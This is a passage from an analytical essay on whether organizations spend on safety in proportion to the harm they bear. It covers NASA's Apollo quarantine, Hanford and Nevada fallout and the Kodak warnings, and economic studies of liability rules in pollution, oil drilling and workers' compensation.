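The danger to Earth was that a mission might bring back alien organisms, which biologists called back contamination. A board of the National Academy of Sciences warned NASA about it in 1960 and again in 1962. Carl Sagan, then a young astronomer, argued that lunar organisms were very unlikely but might multiply explosively if they reached Earth. He and others were thinking of diseases such as smallpox and measles, which had killed millions of people in populations with no previous exposure to them.

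NASA eventually adopted a plan to isolate the astronauts, the rocks and the spacecraft until 21 days after the crew's first exposure to lunar dust. *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter 2001) describes each step. The astronauts would vacuum the dust from their cabin on the way home. After landing in the Pacific, they would put on sealed suits with filtered breathing masks, ride a helicopter to an aircraft carrier and enter a converted travel trailer. The trailer, with the crew inside, would then travel by ship, aircraft and truck to the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston. Technicians there would handle the rocks through gloves fixed into sealed cabinets, and would expose animals and plants to the dust to see whether they fell ill.

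In 1965 NASA's planners expected the laboratory to cost $9.1 million to build, $7 million to equip and $1.6 million a year to run. Congress gave them $8.1 million for the building, so construction and equipment together came to about $15 million, less than 0.1% of Apollo's budget.

Even that figure overstates what NASA spent to protect Earth, because the building also protected the lunar rocks from contamination. In May 1964 the center in Houston had asked for just over $9 million for a laboratory to open and study them. The design still included no quarantine on July 7, according to a timeline from the National Academies Press. Quarantine made the laboratory much larger and more complicated, but some of the $15 million paid for research that NASA would have wanted anyway.

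### Where the two dangers conflicted

The Public Health Service wanted the spacecraft to stay sealed until it reached the laboratory. This would have required lifting it out of the ocean by crane with the astronauts inside and filtering any organisms from the air it vented. NASA's recovery engineers objected that the spacecraft was too heavy to lift safely with a crew aboard. Deke Slayton, a former Mercury astronaut who directed flight crew operations, refused to let his crews take the risk. He also said that with filters in place, heat and carbon dioxide would reach dangerous levels within about ten minutes.

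NASA won the argument over opening the spacecraft at sea. In 1969 Wolf Vishniac, who represented the National Academy of Sciences on the committee overseeing the quarantine, complained that Apollo's "irresistible progress" was overriding the restraints on it. The committee's chairman, David Sencer of the Centers for Disease Control, protested to the head of NASA that opening the spacecraft at sea violated the whole idea of containment. He still accepted NASA's plan for the first landing, on condition that the crew followed strict cleaning procedures. As a compromise, the astronauts wore sealed suits, but they found seawater inside them, so the suits may have leaked.

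The historian Dagomar Degroot of Georgetown University went through the quarantine records for his 2023 *Isis* paper, *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?* Scoles, in *Cosmic luck*, reported his conclusion that the protections were inadequate to a degree not widely known before. The capsule vented cabin air during its descent to protect the crew from carbon dioxide poisoning, and recovery swimmers opened its hatch at sea. Any organisms in the cabin could have escaped either time, before the astronauts reached the ship.

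Containment also failed in the laboratory, where gloves tore and a leaking steam sterilizer sprayed four workers with contaminated liquid. Carter counted two breaches, which put six workers into quarantine, and thought the building worked well. Degroot's research put the number of exposed workers at 24, according to *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not*. He judged that the most likely kinds of lunar microbe would have infected the crew and escaped both at sea and from the laboratory. "The quarantine protocol looked like a success only because it was not needed", he wrote in a passage quoted in IFLScience's *After returning from the Moon the Apollo 11 crew quarantined*.

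Degroot found that NASA put likely risks to astronauts ahead of unlikely risks to society, according to Fast Company Middle East's *NASA’s Apollo 11 moon quarantine was hiding a dangerous secret*. For example, the rules for medical emergencies allowed doctors to move an astronaut to a hospital if he became seriously ill during quarantine. Sagan and the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a lunar disease would therefore break the quarantine by making someone sick.

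Other weaknesses had nothing to do with crew safety. In a rehearsal in March 1969, every section of the laboratory had at least one break in containment. Sencer refused to certify it and listed 22 necessary actions. NASA then brought in experienced engineers to fix the problems, but nobody inspected the laboratory to confirm the changes. The last readiness certificate was signed less than a day before the crew returned. An earlier proposal to test the building with Q fever, a disease that incapacitates people for several days, had failed because a leak might have sickened much of Houston.

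NASA accepted a long delay to fix a danger to its crews but did not postpone the landing to prove that the laboratory could contain an organism. More testing might have delayed the launch, but it would not have put any astronaut at risk, so this comparison supports the claim better than the argument over the crane does.

### Did NASA choose to protect Earth?

A more favorable reading is that NASA took great care over a theoretical danger. It isolated three national heroes for three weeks, gave up some of its scarce lunar samples for biological tests, and spent millions of dollars guarding against microbes that few scientists believed existed. In the foreword to Meltzer's *When Biospheres Collide* (2011), Cassie Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, said the public could be proud of NASA's efforts to act responsibly and communicate openly.

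Outsiders pushed NASA to do all this at almost every stage, so it is weaker evidence against the claim than if NASA had acted voluntarily. NASA took little notice of the Academy's warnings in 1960 and 1962. In 1963 Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked about the danger at a budget hearing, and NASA promised to study it. The laboratory got a quarantine only after a conference in July 1964 that included the Army, the Department of Agriculture and the National Institutes of Health. Even then, the emphasis on lunar organisms surprised people in Houston, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*.

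The Public Health Service could put the most pressure on NASA because it had legal power to keep communicable diseases out of the country. One of its officials, James Goddard, warned NASA that immigration officers would not admit the returning astronauts unless recovery procedures changed drastically. Goddard thought a proper quarantine program might cost $50 million and take four years. The Departments of Agriculture and the Interior claimed authority over threats to crops and wildlife. NASA managers conceded that they had a moral duty to prevent contamination, but they did so during this dispute.

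Some people who ran the program resented the quarantine requirement. Charles Berry, the physician responsible for preventing back contamination at the Houston center, complained to the head of the center's science directorate that the staff there treated quarantine as an "imposed operation to be done the easiest way possible". The flight director Christopher Kraft later called it "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory". The requirement also had support inside NASA. Before the July 1964 conference, a team of biological experts advising the agency's science office had asked for a barrier against lunar organisms.

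The agencies' power weakened as the landing approached. Under an agreement signed in August 1967, they could not take any action affecting the lunar program unless every member of the oversight committee recommended it. NASA was a member, so it had a veto. It also kept the right to break containment without consulting the committee if a mission's safety required it. The agencies could make NASA build a laboratory and write procedures, but they could no longer keep the astronauts out of the country over NASA's objection.

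The astronauts had much more influence than the people who might have caught a lunar disease. Slayton could refuse a procedure on the astronauts' behalf, and after the fire NASA planned no crewed flight until they were completely satisfied with the spacecraft. Those who might have caught a disease were represented in the negotiations only by agencies whose objections NASA could block. Coase's argument about bargaining would predict roughly this difference.

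### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

NASA's priorities could still have been right, because a fire or a sinking capsule was much more likely than a lunar plague. The two dangers differed in probability as well as in who would suffer. Multiplying the chance of each by the number of deaths it would cause makes them easier to compare.

In March 1966 George Mueller, who headed crewed spaceflight at NASA, told Congress that the chance of bringing back deadly material was "one in a hundred million". Later that year he put it at one in a billion. He attributed the estimates to biologists, but nobody had any data to check them. About 3.6 billion people were alive in 1969. If a lunar organism would have killed everyone, the first estimate implies 36 expected deaths and the second implies 3.6. Both figures are higher than the three people in an Apollo crew.

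The argument over the crane depended on how many of those deaths a sealed recovery would have prevented and how many others it would have caused. Suppose, for illustration, that lifting the sealed capsule had halved the chance of an organism escaping but added a 1% chance of killing all three astronauts, and that 300,000 people worked on Apollo. Mueller's first estimate then gives the following expected deaths.

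| Whose deaths count | Prevented by a sealed recovery | Caused by a sealed recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on Earth | 18 | 0.03 |
| Only people who worked on Apollo | 0.0015 | 0.03 |

The sealed recovery is clearly better if everyone counts, but clearly worse if only Apollo's own people do. Although a worldwide plague would kill them too, they would make up only about one in 12,000 of the dead, so the program would bear very little of the harm. NASA's decision matches the second row.

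Someone who cared about everyone but thought Mueller's estimates were much too high could also have chosen to open the capsule at sea. Mueller was estimating the chance of bringing back something deadly, and most deadly organisms don't kill everybody. If fewer than one in 600 such organisms could have wiped out humanity and the rest had done little harm, opening the capsule at sea would have been the safer choice in this example. Keeping it sealed would also have achieved little if the laboratory was going to leak anyway. Kraft thought the whole danger was far-fetched, so he would have had no reason to risk a crew over it.

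The case for delaying the landing is weaker than the case for the crane. If a delay as costly as the one after the fire had halved the chance of an organism escaping, NASA would have paid about $26 million for each expected death it prevented. At odds of one in a billion, it would have paid about $260 million. Even in 1960s dollars, both sums exceed the value American regulators usually place on a life today. Coase's point about costly filters applies here, and NASA may have been right not to wait. But the calculation leaves out future generations. Counting them would greatly strengthen the case for delay, because an organism that killed everyone would also prevent all later lives.

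Apollo therefore gives the claim only modest support. When a precaution for Earth endangered the crew, NASA put the crew first, and it gave up far more time and money after the fire than for the quarantine. But the difference in probability between the two dangers could explain much of this, and so could the fact that the fire had happened while the plague was hypothetical.

The period before the fire is a fairer comparison, because neither danger had yet killed an Apollo crew member or anyone outside the program. Experts had published warnings about both, and NASA was slow to act on them. A fire was much more likely and would harm people NASA badly needed, so if the claim is right, NASA should have handled that danger better. Managers did make 39 of the 45 changes the astronauts requested to the early spacecraft, but they left the cabin full of flammable material and the pad without a rescue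 team. They were able to correct those mistakes after the fire because the program survived it. They might not have had that chance if a lunar organism had spread around the world.

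## Whom did the American bomb program protect from radiation?

The lunar plague never came, but the American nuclear weapons program spread radioactive iodine over farms and towns for years while it monitored the radiation reaching its own staff. The Army's Manhattan Project ran the program during the Second World War, and a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over under a 1946 law. The Commission developed and tested weapons, promoted peaceful uses of atomic energy, and was responsible for protecting the public from the hazards of those peaceful uses (Mazuzan and Walker, *Controlling the Atom*, 1984). Health officials could threaten to keep NASA's astronauts out of the country, but they had no similar leverage over the bomb program, which did much of its work in secret.

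### Hanford's hurry

Hanford made plutonium by irradiating uranium fuel in reactors. Workers then dissolved the fuel to extract the plutonium, which released iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine, through the plant's stacks. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, so the simplest precaution was to store the fuel before dissolving it. About 65% of the iodine-131 remains after five days, 7% after a month and less than one part in five million after six months.

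In its first years, Hanford waited only a few days before recovering plutonium because the work was urgent, according to the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions* on the official dose reconstruction, a project to estimate how much radiation Hanford's neighbors received. The plant released 685,000 curies of iodine-131 from 1944 to 1947, according to the National Academies' *Objectives and Goals of HEDR*. (A curie is the amount of a radioactive substance in which 37 billion atoms decay each second.) *About Exposure to I-131*, from the federal Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, puts the total release of radioactive iodine at 740,000 curies, so more than nine tenths of it escaped in those first four years.

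The main drawback of storage at Hanford would have been delay. An extra month of cooling would have delayed the first plutonium by a month, after which deliveries would have continued at the same rate. In 1945 the program would not accept that delay because it was trying to finish a weapon during a war.

Hanford later extended the cooling time to about six months. The people downwind still didn't know about the iodine, so the plant accepted the delay without pressure from them, which counts somewhat against the claim. The change fits the contest effect better, because the wartime deadline had passed while the program's share of the harm had hardly changed. The precaution also helped Hanford's own employees, many of whom were raising families nearby.

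The program suspended its precautions in the Green Run of December 1949. Hanford dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, without the usual filtering, so that the Air Force could practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants. Later estimates of the iodine-131 released range from about 5,500 to 12,000 curies. The Green Run became notorious because officials planned it, but it accounted for only 1 or 2% of the iodine-131 Hanford released, and rushed routine production contaminated the area far more.

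### A limit for workers and a limit for milk

Hanford closely tracked its employees' exposure. Workers carried film badges and pocket meters, and the plant used the Manhattan Project's limit of a tenth of a roentgen of external radiation a day. Families living downwind had no badges and did not know to ask for them.

A badge would not have warned them about the main danger, which was iodine-131 in milk. Iodine-131 settles on pasture, and a cow grazes a wide area each day and passes some of the iodine into her milk. When people drink the milk, the iodine concentrates in the thyroid, a gland in the neck that uses iodine to make hormones. Air that is safe for a worker to breathe can therefore contaminate milk enough to endanger a child.

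At a United Nations conference in 1955, three scientists from General Electric, the company then running Hanford, estimated that the permitted level of iodine-131 in air was 10,000 times too high for grazing animals (quoted in Ortmeyer and Makhijani, *Let Them Drink Milk*, 1997). The level had to be cut by roughly as much to protect people who drank milk from contaminated pastures.

Hanford's managers may not have understood this in 1945. Researchers had studied iodine in animals' thyroids since the 1940s, but the earliest work on milk that Ortmeyer and Makhijani cite is from 1953, when Hanford scientists fed iodine-131 to sheep and measured it in their milk. The largest releases had ended by then. Ignorance is a reasonable partial defense of what the plant did during the war, but not of the decades of silence that followed.

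In the dose reconstruction's preliminary results, downwind infants who drank milk from cows on pasture received a median thyroid dose of 68 rad (a rad is a unit of the energy that radiation deposits in tissue). These infants made up about 0.5% of the population in the project's first phase. Perhaps one person in 25,000 received more than 2,500 rad.

Residents learned of the releases in 1986, when activists and journalists got the government to publish Hanford's records. Tim Connor, a researcher whose mother's family came from nearby Pasco, told a Senate subcommittee in 1997 that an official had announced that day, "There is no reason to expect observable harm." He added that the government had been paying people at Hanford to study the health effects of radiation the whole time (U.S. Senate Committee on Appropriations, *Radioactive Fallout From Nuclear Testing at Nevada Test Site, 1950-60*,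 1998).

### Fallout from Nevada

In January 1951 the Commission began exploding bombs in the Nevada desert. An Air Force meteorologist had advised in 1948 that an East Coast site would be better, because winds over the United States blow mainly from the west. Ortmeyer and Makhijani report that the planners chose a western site partly because it was close to the weapons laboratories, which would help in "accelerating the pace of the weapons development program." Gordon Dunning, an adviser to the Commission, gave a more favorable reason in *Protective and Remedial Measures Taken Following Three Incidents of Fallout* (1968), writing that the planners picked southern Nevada largely because so few people lived there.

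Iodine from the explosions reached people by the same route as Hanford's. In the dry West, particles settled directly on the grass. Farther east, rain washed most of the iodine out of the clouds and left hot spots hundreds of miles from the test site. After one test in April 1953, students in a radiochemistry class near Albany, New York, got Geiger counter readings up to 1,000 times the normal level.

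Children received the largest doses because they drank more milk and had smaller thyroids. Farm children received even more because their milk was fresher. Andrea McGuire, an Iowa physician, testified that milk sold through a dairy typically reached the table 14 days after milking, while her husband's family drank theirs within 12 hours. Because iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, a glass from their cow would have contained about three times as much of it as the same milk after two weeks.

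Congress asked for a study of these exposures in 1982, and the National Cancer Institute published it in 1997. The study covered 90 tests that together released roughly 150 million curies of iodine-131, about 200 times Hanford's total. These are its estimates of the cumulative dose to the thyroid.

| Group | Average dose |
|---|---|
| All Americans | 2 rad |
| Residents of the five most exposed counties | 12 to 16 rad |
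| Children nationwide | 6 to 14 rad |
| Children in the 24 most contaminated counties | 27 to 112 rad |

The averages could be wrong by a factor of three or more, because the researchers had few measurements from the 1950s and had to model the wind, the rain and the milk supply. Estimates for individuals are even less certain.

The institute estimated that the fallout would cause 10,000 to 75,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer over the lifetimes of the people exposed. The higher figure would be about 20% more thyroid cancers than otherwise expected, and it assumes that iodine-131 inside the body is as dangerous as the same dose of X-rays. Between 5 and 10% of thyroid cancers are eventually fatal, so roughly 500 to 7,500 people would die from the extra cases. A later calculation gave a central estimate of 49,000 cases, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000.

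In 1997 there was little direct evidence of these cancers. Richard Klausner, the institute's director, told the subcommittee that preliminary analyses had found no obvious link between thyroid cancer rates and the most exposed areas. But people move, which weakens such comparisons. For example, three of McGuire's in-laws grew up on the same farm and later developed thyroid cancer, but only one still lived in Iowa when diagnosed. Joseph Lyon of the University of Utah had followed about 2,500 children from Utah, Nevada and Arizona, and found roughly three times as many thyroid tumors among the most heavily exposed. Only eight of the tumors were cancers, which was too few to be conclusive.

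### Kodak's fogged film

Photographic film is sensitive to radiation, so the Eastman Kodak Company noticed the bomb program's fallout before the public did. Kodak had already had problems with recycled cardboard contaminated by the radium industry. According to ORAU's *Kodak Film Fogged by the Trinity Test (1945)*, the company had arranged for an Indiana mill to make cleaner board from selected materials. On July 16, 1945, the Manhattan Project exploded the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test in New Mexico. Spots soon appeared on X-ray film packed in board that the mill had made on August 6.

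Webb (1949), a Kodak physicist, traced the cause in *The Fogging of Photographic Film by Radioactive Contaminants in Cardboard Packaging Materials*. He found no alpha radiation in the board, which ruled out natural radioactive materials. The contaminant lost half its radioactivity in about 30 days, consistent with cerium-141, a product of nuclear fission. He concluded that the wind had probably carried it from New Mexico and that it had entered the mill in river water.

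After the first Nevada test in 1951, snow fell on Kodak's headquarters in Rochester, New York, and the company's Geiger counters read 25 times the normal level. Ortmeyer and Makhijani write that Kodak complained to the Commission and threatened to sue. The Commission then agreed to provide "advance information on future tests", including where it expected radioactive material to fall. Ortmeyer and Makhijani cite a Commission report of January 1952.

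The best account of how the arrangement worked is *Cooperation with the Photographic Industry* (1954), a memo by Merril Eisenbud, who directed the Commission's health and safety laboratory in New York. Eisenbud recorded that Kodak put its measurable losses from weapons tests since the beginning of 1951 at $276,701. During the spring tests of 1953, his office spoke to the industry's trade association every day, including weekends, for several days after each explosion. It passed on the predicted path of the cloud and the areas where wet or dry fallout was likely. It also gave secret information to a committee of industry scientists with security clearances.

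Film manufacturers could use these forecasts to avoid contaminated water and materials, or to store materials until the iodine had decayed. Dairies could have done much the same by feeding cows stored hay or turning fresh milk into cheese. But according to Ortmeyer and Makhijani, the Commission didn't give similar information to milk producers or milk drinkers.

In 1954 most warnings to film makers arrived after the contamination had begun, and one company had to shut down twice because of radioactive water even though the Commission had predicted no significant fallout. The trade association complained, and Eisenbud agreed that it had good reason. He suggested that officials in Washington meet the industry to work out what it needed.

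### What the record supports

Many later accounts rely on the Senate hearing of October 1, 1997. Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa, who had thyroid disease, told the subcommittee that Kodak had complained and that the government had warned the whole film industry. "Where, I ask, were the maps for dairy farmers?" he said. But Harkin was summarizing an early copy of Ortmeyer and Makhijani's article, so his statement is not independent evidence for the article's claims. He did not mention a threat to sue.

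The evidence for that threat is the Commission's 1952 report. *Popular Mechanics* later obtained declassified documents from the same year, and a passage that the blog Isegoria quotes dates the threat to March 1951. It also describes an earlier press release that Kodak issued with the Commission's permission. The release said that the Rochester snow was radioactive but that there was "no possibility of harm to humans and animals."

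The warnings are better documented, since Eisenbud described them while they were still being issued. In *U.S. Warned Film Plants, Not Public, About Nuclear Fallout*, Wald (1997) also got confirmation from the trade association's executive vice president, who had, though, joined the group only in 1967. Kodak's spokesman told Wald that nobody still at the company knew whether it had received warnings.

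Some retellings add details that the older sources don't support. Fstoppers' *How Kodak Discovered the Atomic Bomb* says iodine-131 contaminated corn husks in 1945, but Webb wrote of strawboard and measured a half-life far too long for iodine-131. Veritasium's *The Nuclear Fallout They Kept Secret* claims that Kodak made a deal not to tell anyone. Webb waited until 1949 to publish, and the industry's scientists with security clearances had to keep the forecasts secret. But neither Eisenbud nor Ortmeyer and Makhijani describe a wider promise of silence, and the Commission mentioned its help to the industry in a report published in 1957.

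### Why film makers and not milk drinkers?

The size of the harm cannot explain who got the forecasts. Even if the fallout caused only 10,000 cancers, each would have to be valued at less than $28 for their total to be smaller than Kodak's measured losses. The two figures cover different periods and leave out other film companies, but no plausible correction would make the film companies' losses larger than the harm from the cancers.

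Kodak was better placed to bargain than a family that drank milk from its own cow. It could detect the fallout within days, had a physicist who could identify the source, could see its losses in its accounts, and had lawyers. A child's cancer might appear twenty years later, with nothing to connect it to a particular test. Few parents knew there was anything to bargain about, which is the obstacle Coase's argument would lead us to expect.

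Kodak's threat to sue probably worked mainly because a lawsuit would have drawn attention to fallout thousands of miles from Nevada and forced officials to answer questions about it. The possible damages probably mattered less, since the money was trivial for a nuclear weapons program and Kodak might well have lost in court.

The Commission may also have warned film makers because doing so carried little risk. A few telephone calls to one association would not frighten anybody, but a public warning about milk might have turned people against the tests and led the Commission to lose its Nevada site. Lyon suspected that officials kept quiet for this reason, and Harkin, speaking to Wald, made a similar guess. If they were right, the two groups differed in how risky it was to warn them as well as in their power to complain, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that power. However,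 the risk fell mostly on the program, and the families would have benefited from a warning.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation. Advance notice of a test could have helped Soviet intelligence, but a warning about milk would still have been useful after the explosion, when people for miles around had already seen the flash. Senator Harry Reid told the subcommittee that he used to get up early to watch.

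Medical uncertainty explains more, especially at first. Radiation too weak to do a person noticeable harm can ruin film, so officials could warn Kodak and still sincerely believe that the public was safe. Estimates given to Congress in 1959 put the typical thyroid dose at 0.2 to 0.4 rad, far below later figures. But evidence about milk was accumulating by 1953, and major test series followed in 1955 and 1957. British officials knew enough in 1957 to have farmers throw away the milk from 200 square miles after a fire at the Windscale plutonium works released at most 27,000 curies of iodine.

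The American government also caused some of its own uncertainty. In 1953 the Public Health Service tested milk in St. George, Utah, by buying a carton from a store, although most families in the area kept cows. A former monitor recalled that the chemical treatment used on milk samples removed any iodine before the measurement. Lyon testified that officials at a White House meeting in 1965 blocked publication of a government study that found about three times the expected leukemia deaths among young people in two Utah counties. They said the study rested on few deaths and might alarm people unduly, but they did not order a larger one.

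### Precautions for residents

The Commission took some precautions to protect people near the test site. Before a 32-kiloton test called Harry on May 19, 1953, its advisers waited 72 hours for suitable winds, but the fallout still drifted toward St. George. According to Dunning, officials blocked roads, washed 40 to 50 cars at government expense and asked the town's 4,500 people to stay indoors for two hours. At other times, the Commission moved families who lived close to the site and paid them for each day away.

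These measures dealt mainly with dust and radiation outside the body. Dunning estimated the lifetime whole-body exposure at St. George from the Harry test at 2.5 rads, and conceded that staying indoors had prevented little of it. The Commission's own researchers later calculated that the test might have given the town's children thyroid doses of 120 to 440 rads, mostly through milk, which nobody had told their parents to stop using.

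Staff got better advice than residents. According to Lyon, a radiation monitor who had spent that day outdoors in St. George found he was contaminated, and his superiors told him to shower thoroughly and burn his clothes. The Commission gave residents no such advice, although doing so would have taken only another radio announcement.

A hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific on March 1, 1954, offers a closer comparison of staff and outsiders. The explosion was twice as powerful as expected, and the wind carried fallout over inhabited islands. The test organization began evacuating 28 of its own members from Rongerik Atoll after 28.5 hours, while the 64 people on nearby Rongelap waited about 51 hours. Dunning put the average exposure at 78 rads for the Americans and 175 for the islanders. Part of the delay occurred because the organization did not survey Rongelap from the air until 31 hours after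 the explosion.

Officials then debated whether to evacuate 154 people from Utirik, a more distant atoll. According to Dunning, they considered that moving the islanders could spare them about 45 roentgens, but that it carried some risk and would draw attention in worldwide discussions of nuclear testing. They also considered that evacuating Rongelap had already settled the main public relations question. The officials decided to evacuate Utirik too. Concern for reputation could discourage precautions as well as encourage them, because protecting people publicly meant admitting that they were in danger.

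In 1962 Utah showed that protecting the milk supply was practical. When iodine levels rose around Salt Lake City that July, the press and worried residents pressured state and city health officials, who met with the milk industry. Of the area's 759 producers, 285 switched their cows to stored feed and another 211 sent their milk to be made into other products. These producers supplied about two thirds of the area's milk. The Federal Radiation Council, whose members included the Commission's chairman and the Secretary of Defense, then called the action premature.

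### A bill that came decades late

Families downwind of the Nevada test site eventually sued. In 1984 a federal judge found the government liable for some of their cancers, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 because federal law protects the government from lawsuits over policy judgments. So even after the residents learned what had happened, they could not use the courts to make the program pay.

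In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, Congress apologized to the people harmed and offered $50,000 to those who had lived in certain counties near the test site and developed a listed disease. They did not have to prove that fallout had caused their illness. The law also covered uranium miners and people who had taken part in the tests. By the time it lapsed in June 2024, the government had paid claimants more than $2.6 billion.

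In July 2025, Congress revived the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, raised the payment for downwinders to $100,000, and extended eligibility to all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico, where the Trinity test took place. Claimants have until the end of 2027 to apply. People downwind of Hanford are still not eligible.

Compensation on this scale might have changed the Commission's decisions if its managers had expected to pay it. Even then, at a discount rate of 4% a year, managers in 1951 would have valued a payment due in 1990 at only about a fifth of its amount. The Commission never had to pay, because Congress had abolished it by 1975. Taxpayers, including the people who had drunk the milk, paid instead.

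## Do firms spend more on safety when law or reputation makes them pay?

The effect of liability on safety is easier to study in ordinary companies than in the Atomic Energy Commission, which did not expect to pay for the fallout. Courts and legislatures sometimes change who pays for a company's accidents without changing its factories, managers or customers. Economists can then compare the company's conduct before and after the change, using companies whose liability stayed the same as a comparison group. Most of these companies were not racing for a large prize, so the comparisons mainly show how a company's conduct depends on the share of the harm it bears, with little influence from the contest effect.

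### A ruling that protected parent companies

American corporations often own their factories through subsidiaries. A parent company normally risks only the money it has put into a subsidiary, so when a cleanup costs more than the subsidiary is worth, the parent can let it go bankrupt and leave others to pay the rest. Superfund, a 1980 federal law, makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, including abandoned ones. The average cleanup costs $43 million. Federal courts in some regions used to make a parent pay if it controlled the polluting subsidiary or had the power to control it. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 1998 in *United States v. Bestfoods*. Since then, a parent has owed money only if it ran the polluting facility itself or abused the corporate form, for example by committing fraud.

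Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, treated the ruling as a natural experiment because it reduced parent companies' liability where courts had been strict and changed little elsewhere. They compared plants in the two sets of regions from 1994 to 2003, using the toxic chemical quantities that plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their main comparison controlled for anything that affected all of a parent's plants, or all plants using a particular chemical, in a given year. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the formerly strict regions increased their ground pollution by 5 to 9% relative to the others.

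Several details suggest that liability was the cause. Plants with no parent company, which the ruling could not have helped, did not pollute more. Emissions to air and water, which Superfund cleanups mostly ignore, showed no clear change. The extra pollution came from subsidiaries with poor credit, the ones most likely to leave a cleanup bill unpaid. Akey and Appel found almost no change in output or employment, but plants became about 15 to 17% less likely to report improving their production process to reduce waste. Companies seem to have polluted more because they spent less on prevention.

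The main weakness of Akey and Appel's analysis is how it handles zeros. In about 85% of the records, a plant released none of the chemical into the ground. Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms, because zero has no logarithm. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, showed that this common adjustment can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. When they repeated the simplest of the pollution comparisons with Poisson regression, which handles zeros directly, the estimated effect changed from +0.047 to −0.050.

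The new estimate is too imprecise to show that liability has no effect, since it is consistent with anything from a fall of about a quarter in pollution to a rise of about a quarter. But the result does make the 5 to 9% figure fragile. That figure is also a change relative to the average logarithm, so it doesn't mean that plants released 5 to 9% more pounds. I would put more weight on the decline in process improvements, which avoids this problem because it depends only on whether a plant reported one. That decline also came from the subsidiaries with poor credit.

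The 2008 *Apex Oil* decision changed the law in the opposite direction, making it harder to escape some cleanup obligations through bankruptcy. This exposed the creditors of financially weak companies to the cost, and those creditors could press the managers who ran the plants. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) reports that lenders then charged more, and that companies near bankruptcy reduced their pollution if they released chemicals the ruling covered.

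### Making Texas drillers post a bond

An oil well that has stopped producing needs plugging, or it may leak into the groundwater. If its owner goes bankrupt first, the state may have to plug it. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond, a guarantee from an outside company to cover cleanup costs up to a fixed amount. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set the premiums based on a producer's finances and safety record. A risky producer therefore paid for some of the danger in advance, even if it no longer existed when a well leaked.

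Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured how producers responded. Each producer had to comply when its annual license came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when to comply. These are the percentages of producers that left the industry in the year before the rule took effect and in the year it did.

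| Producers by size | Left in the year before | Left in the year of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The smallest fifth of companies had revenues below about $27,000 a year, so they could not have paid for a serious accident. Larger companies had assets to lose, so they already bore more of the harm they might cause. That would explain why the rule barely affected them.

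The environmental improvements were large. Boomhower found that departing producers left 65% fewer orphan wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25% overall and by 33% among the smallest 80% of producers, while large drillers' violations hardly changed. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by about 69% per active drilling rig.

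The blowout figure is the least certain. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so he used statewide totals, which better drilling methods might also have reduced. Using Louisiana as a comparison lowers the estimate to 51%. He also measured the change from June 2001, when the law passed, although producers didn't need bonds until the following year.

More importantly, Texas became safer partly because different companies were running the wells. Many of the producers with the worst records left, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records. The public benefits from that change too, but only extra precautions by the producers that remained are evidence that an organization spends more on safety when it bears more of the harm.

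The bonds were also too small to make producers bear the full cost. They covered only one sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Some companies will also avoid paying for safety if a liability rule leaves them a cheaper option. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* describes companies selling aging wells to smaller and smaller owners until the last one can't afford to plug them. A producer can also put off plugging a well by keeping it barely running. Industry analysts and environmental advocates have heard claims that companies do this, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026).

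### Insurance for injured workers

Workers' compensation pays people injured on the job, whoever was at fault. Employers usually buy insurance to cover it, and a large employer with many injuries generally pays higher premiums. This makes some of the harm to workers a regular business expense.

Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, estimated that the rate of deaths on the job would rise by more than 20% without workers' compensation. They combined a 1982 household survey with then-new federal records of deaths at work, and examined how death rates varied with the benefits available to injured workers. The effect of higher premiums on employers appeared to outweigh any extra risk-taking by workers because they were insured.

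This effect is larger than the disputed increase in pollution after *Bestfoods*, but the method is weaker because Moore and Viscusi had no sudden change in the law to study. They compared workers who mostly had some compensation and inferred from the differences what would happen with none. Places with generous benefits may have been safer for other reasons. Employers also don't bear the whole cost of the insurance, because workers accept lower wages in return for the coverage. Viscusi and Moore found that about 10% of the total wage reduction came instead from the insurance making the work less dangerous.

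Workers' compensation is one of several ways employers pay for harm to their employees. Leeth (2012), writing for the Mercatus Center, a research group that favors free markets, argued that the labor market, workers' compensation and lawsuits together give employers far stronger incentives to prevent injuries than federal safety inspectors do. People who live downwind of a factory can't ask its owner for higher wages or claim workers' compensation, so they have to rely on regulators, courts or the owner's concern for the company's reputation.

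### What a scandal costs beyond the fine

Economists usually measure a reputational penalty by starting with the fall in a company's share price when investors learn of its misconduct. They subtract the general movement of the market, then the fines, damages and repair costs the company will have to pay. Suppose a company worth $1 billion falls 1% more than the market after a chemical spill, a loss of $10 million. If the fines, damages and repair costs come to $9 million, the reputational penalty is $1 million.

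*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental rules lost market value, but that the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. A summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova, under the same title, gives the sample as 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. On average, investors apparently expected companies to pay the legal penalties and then carry on as usual.

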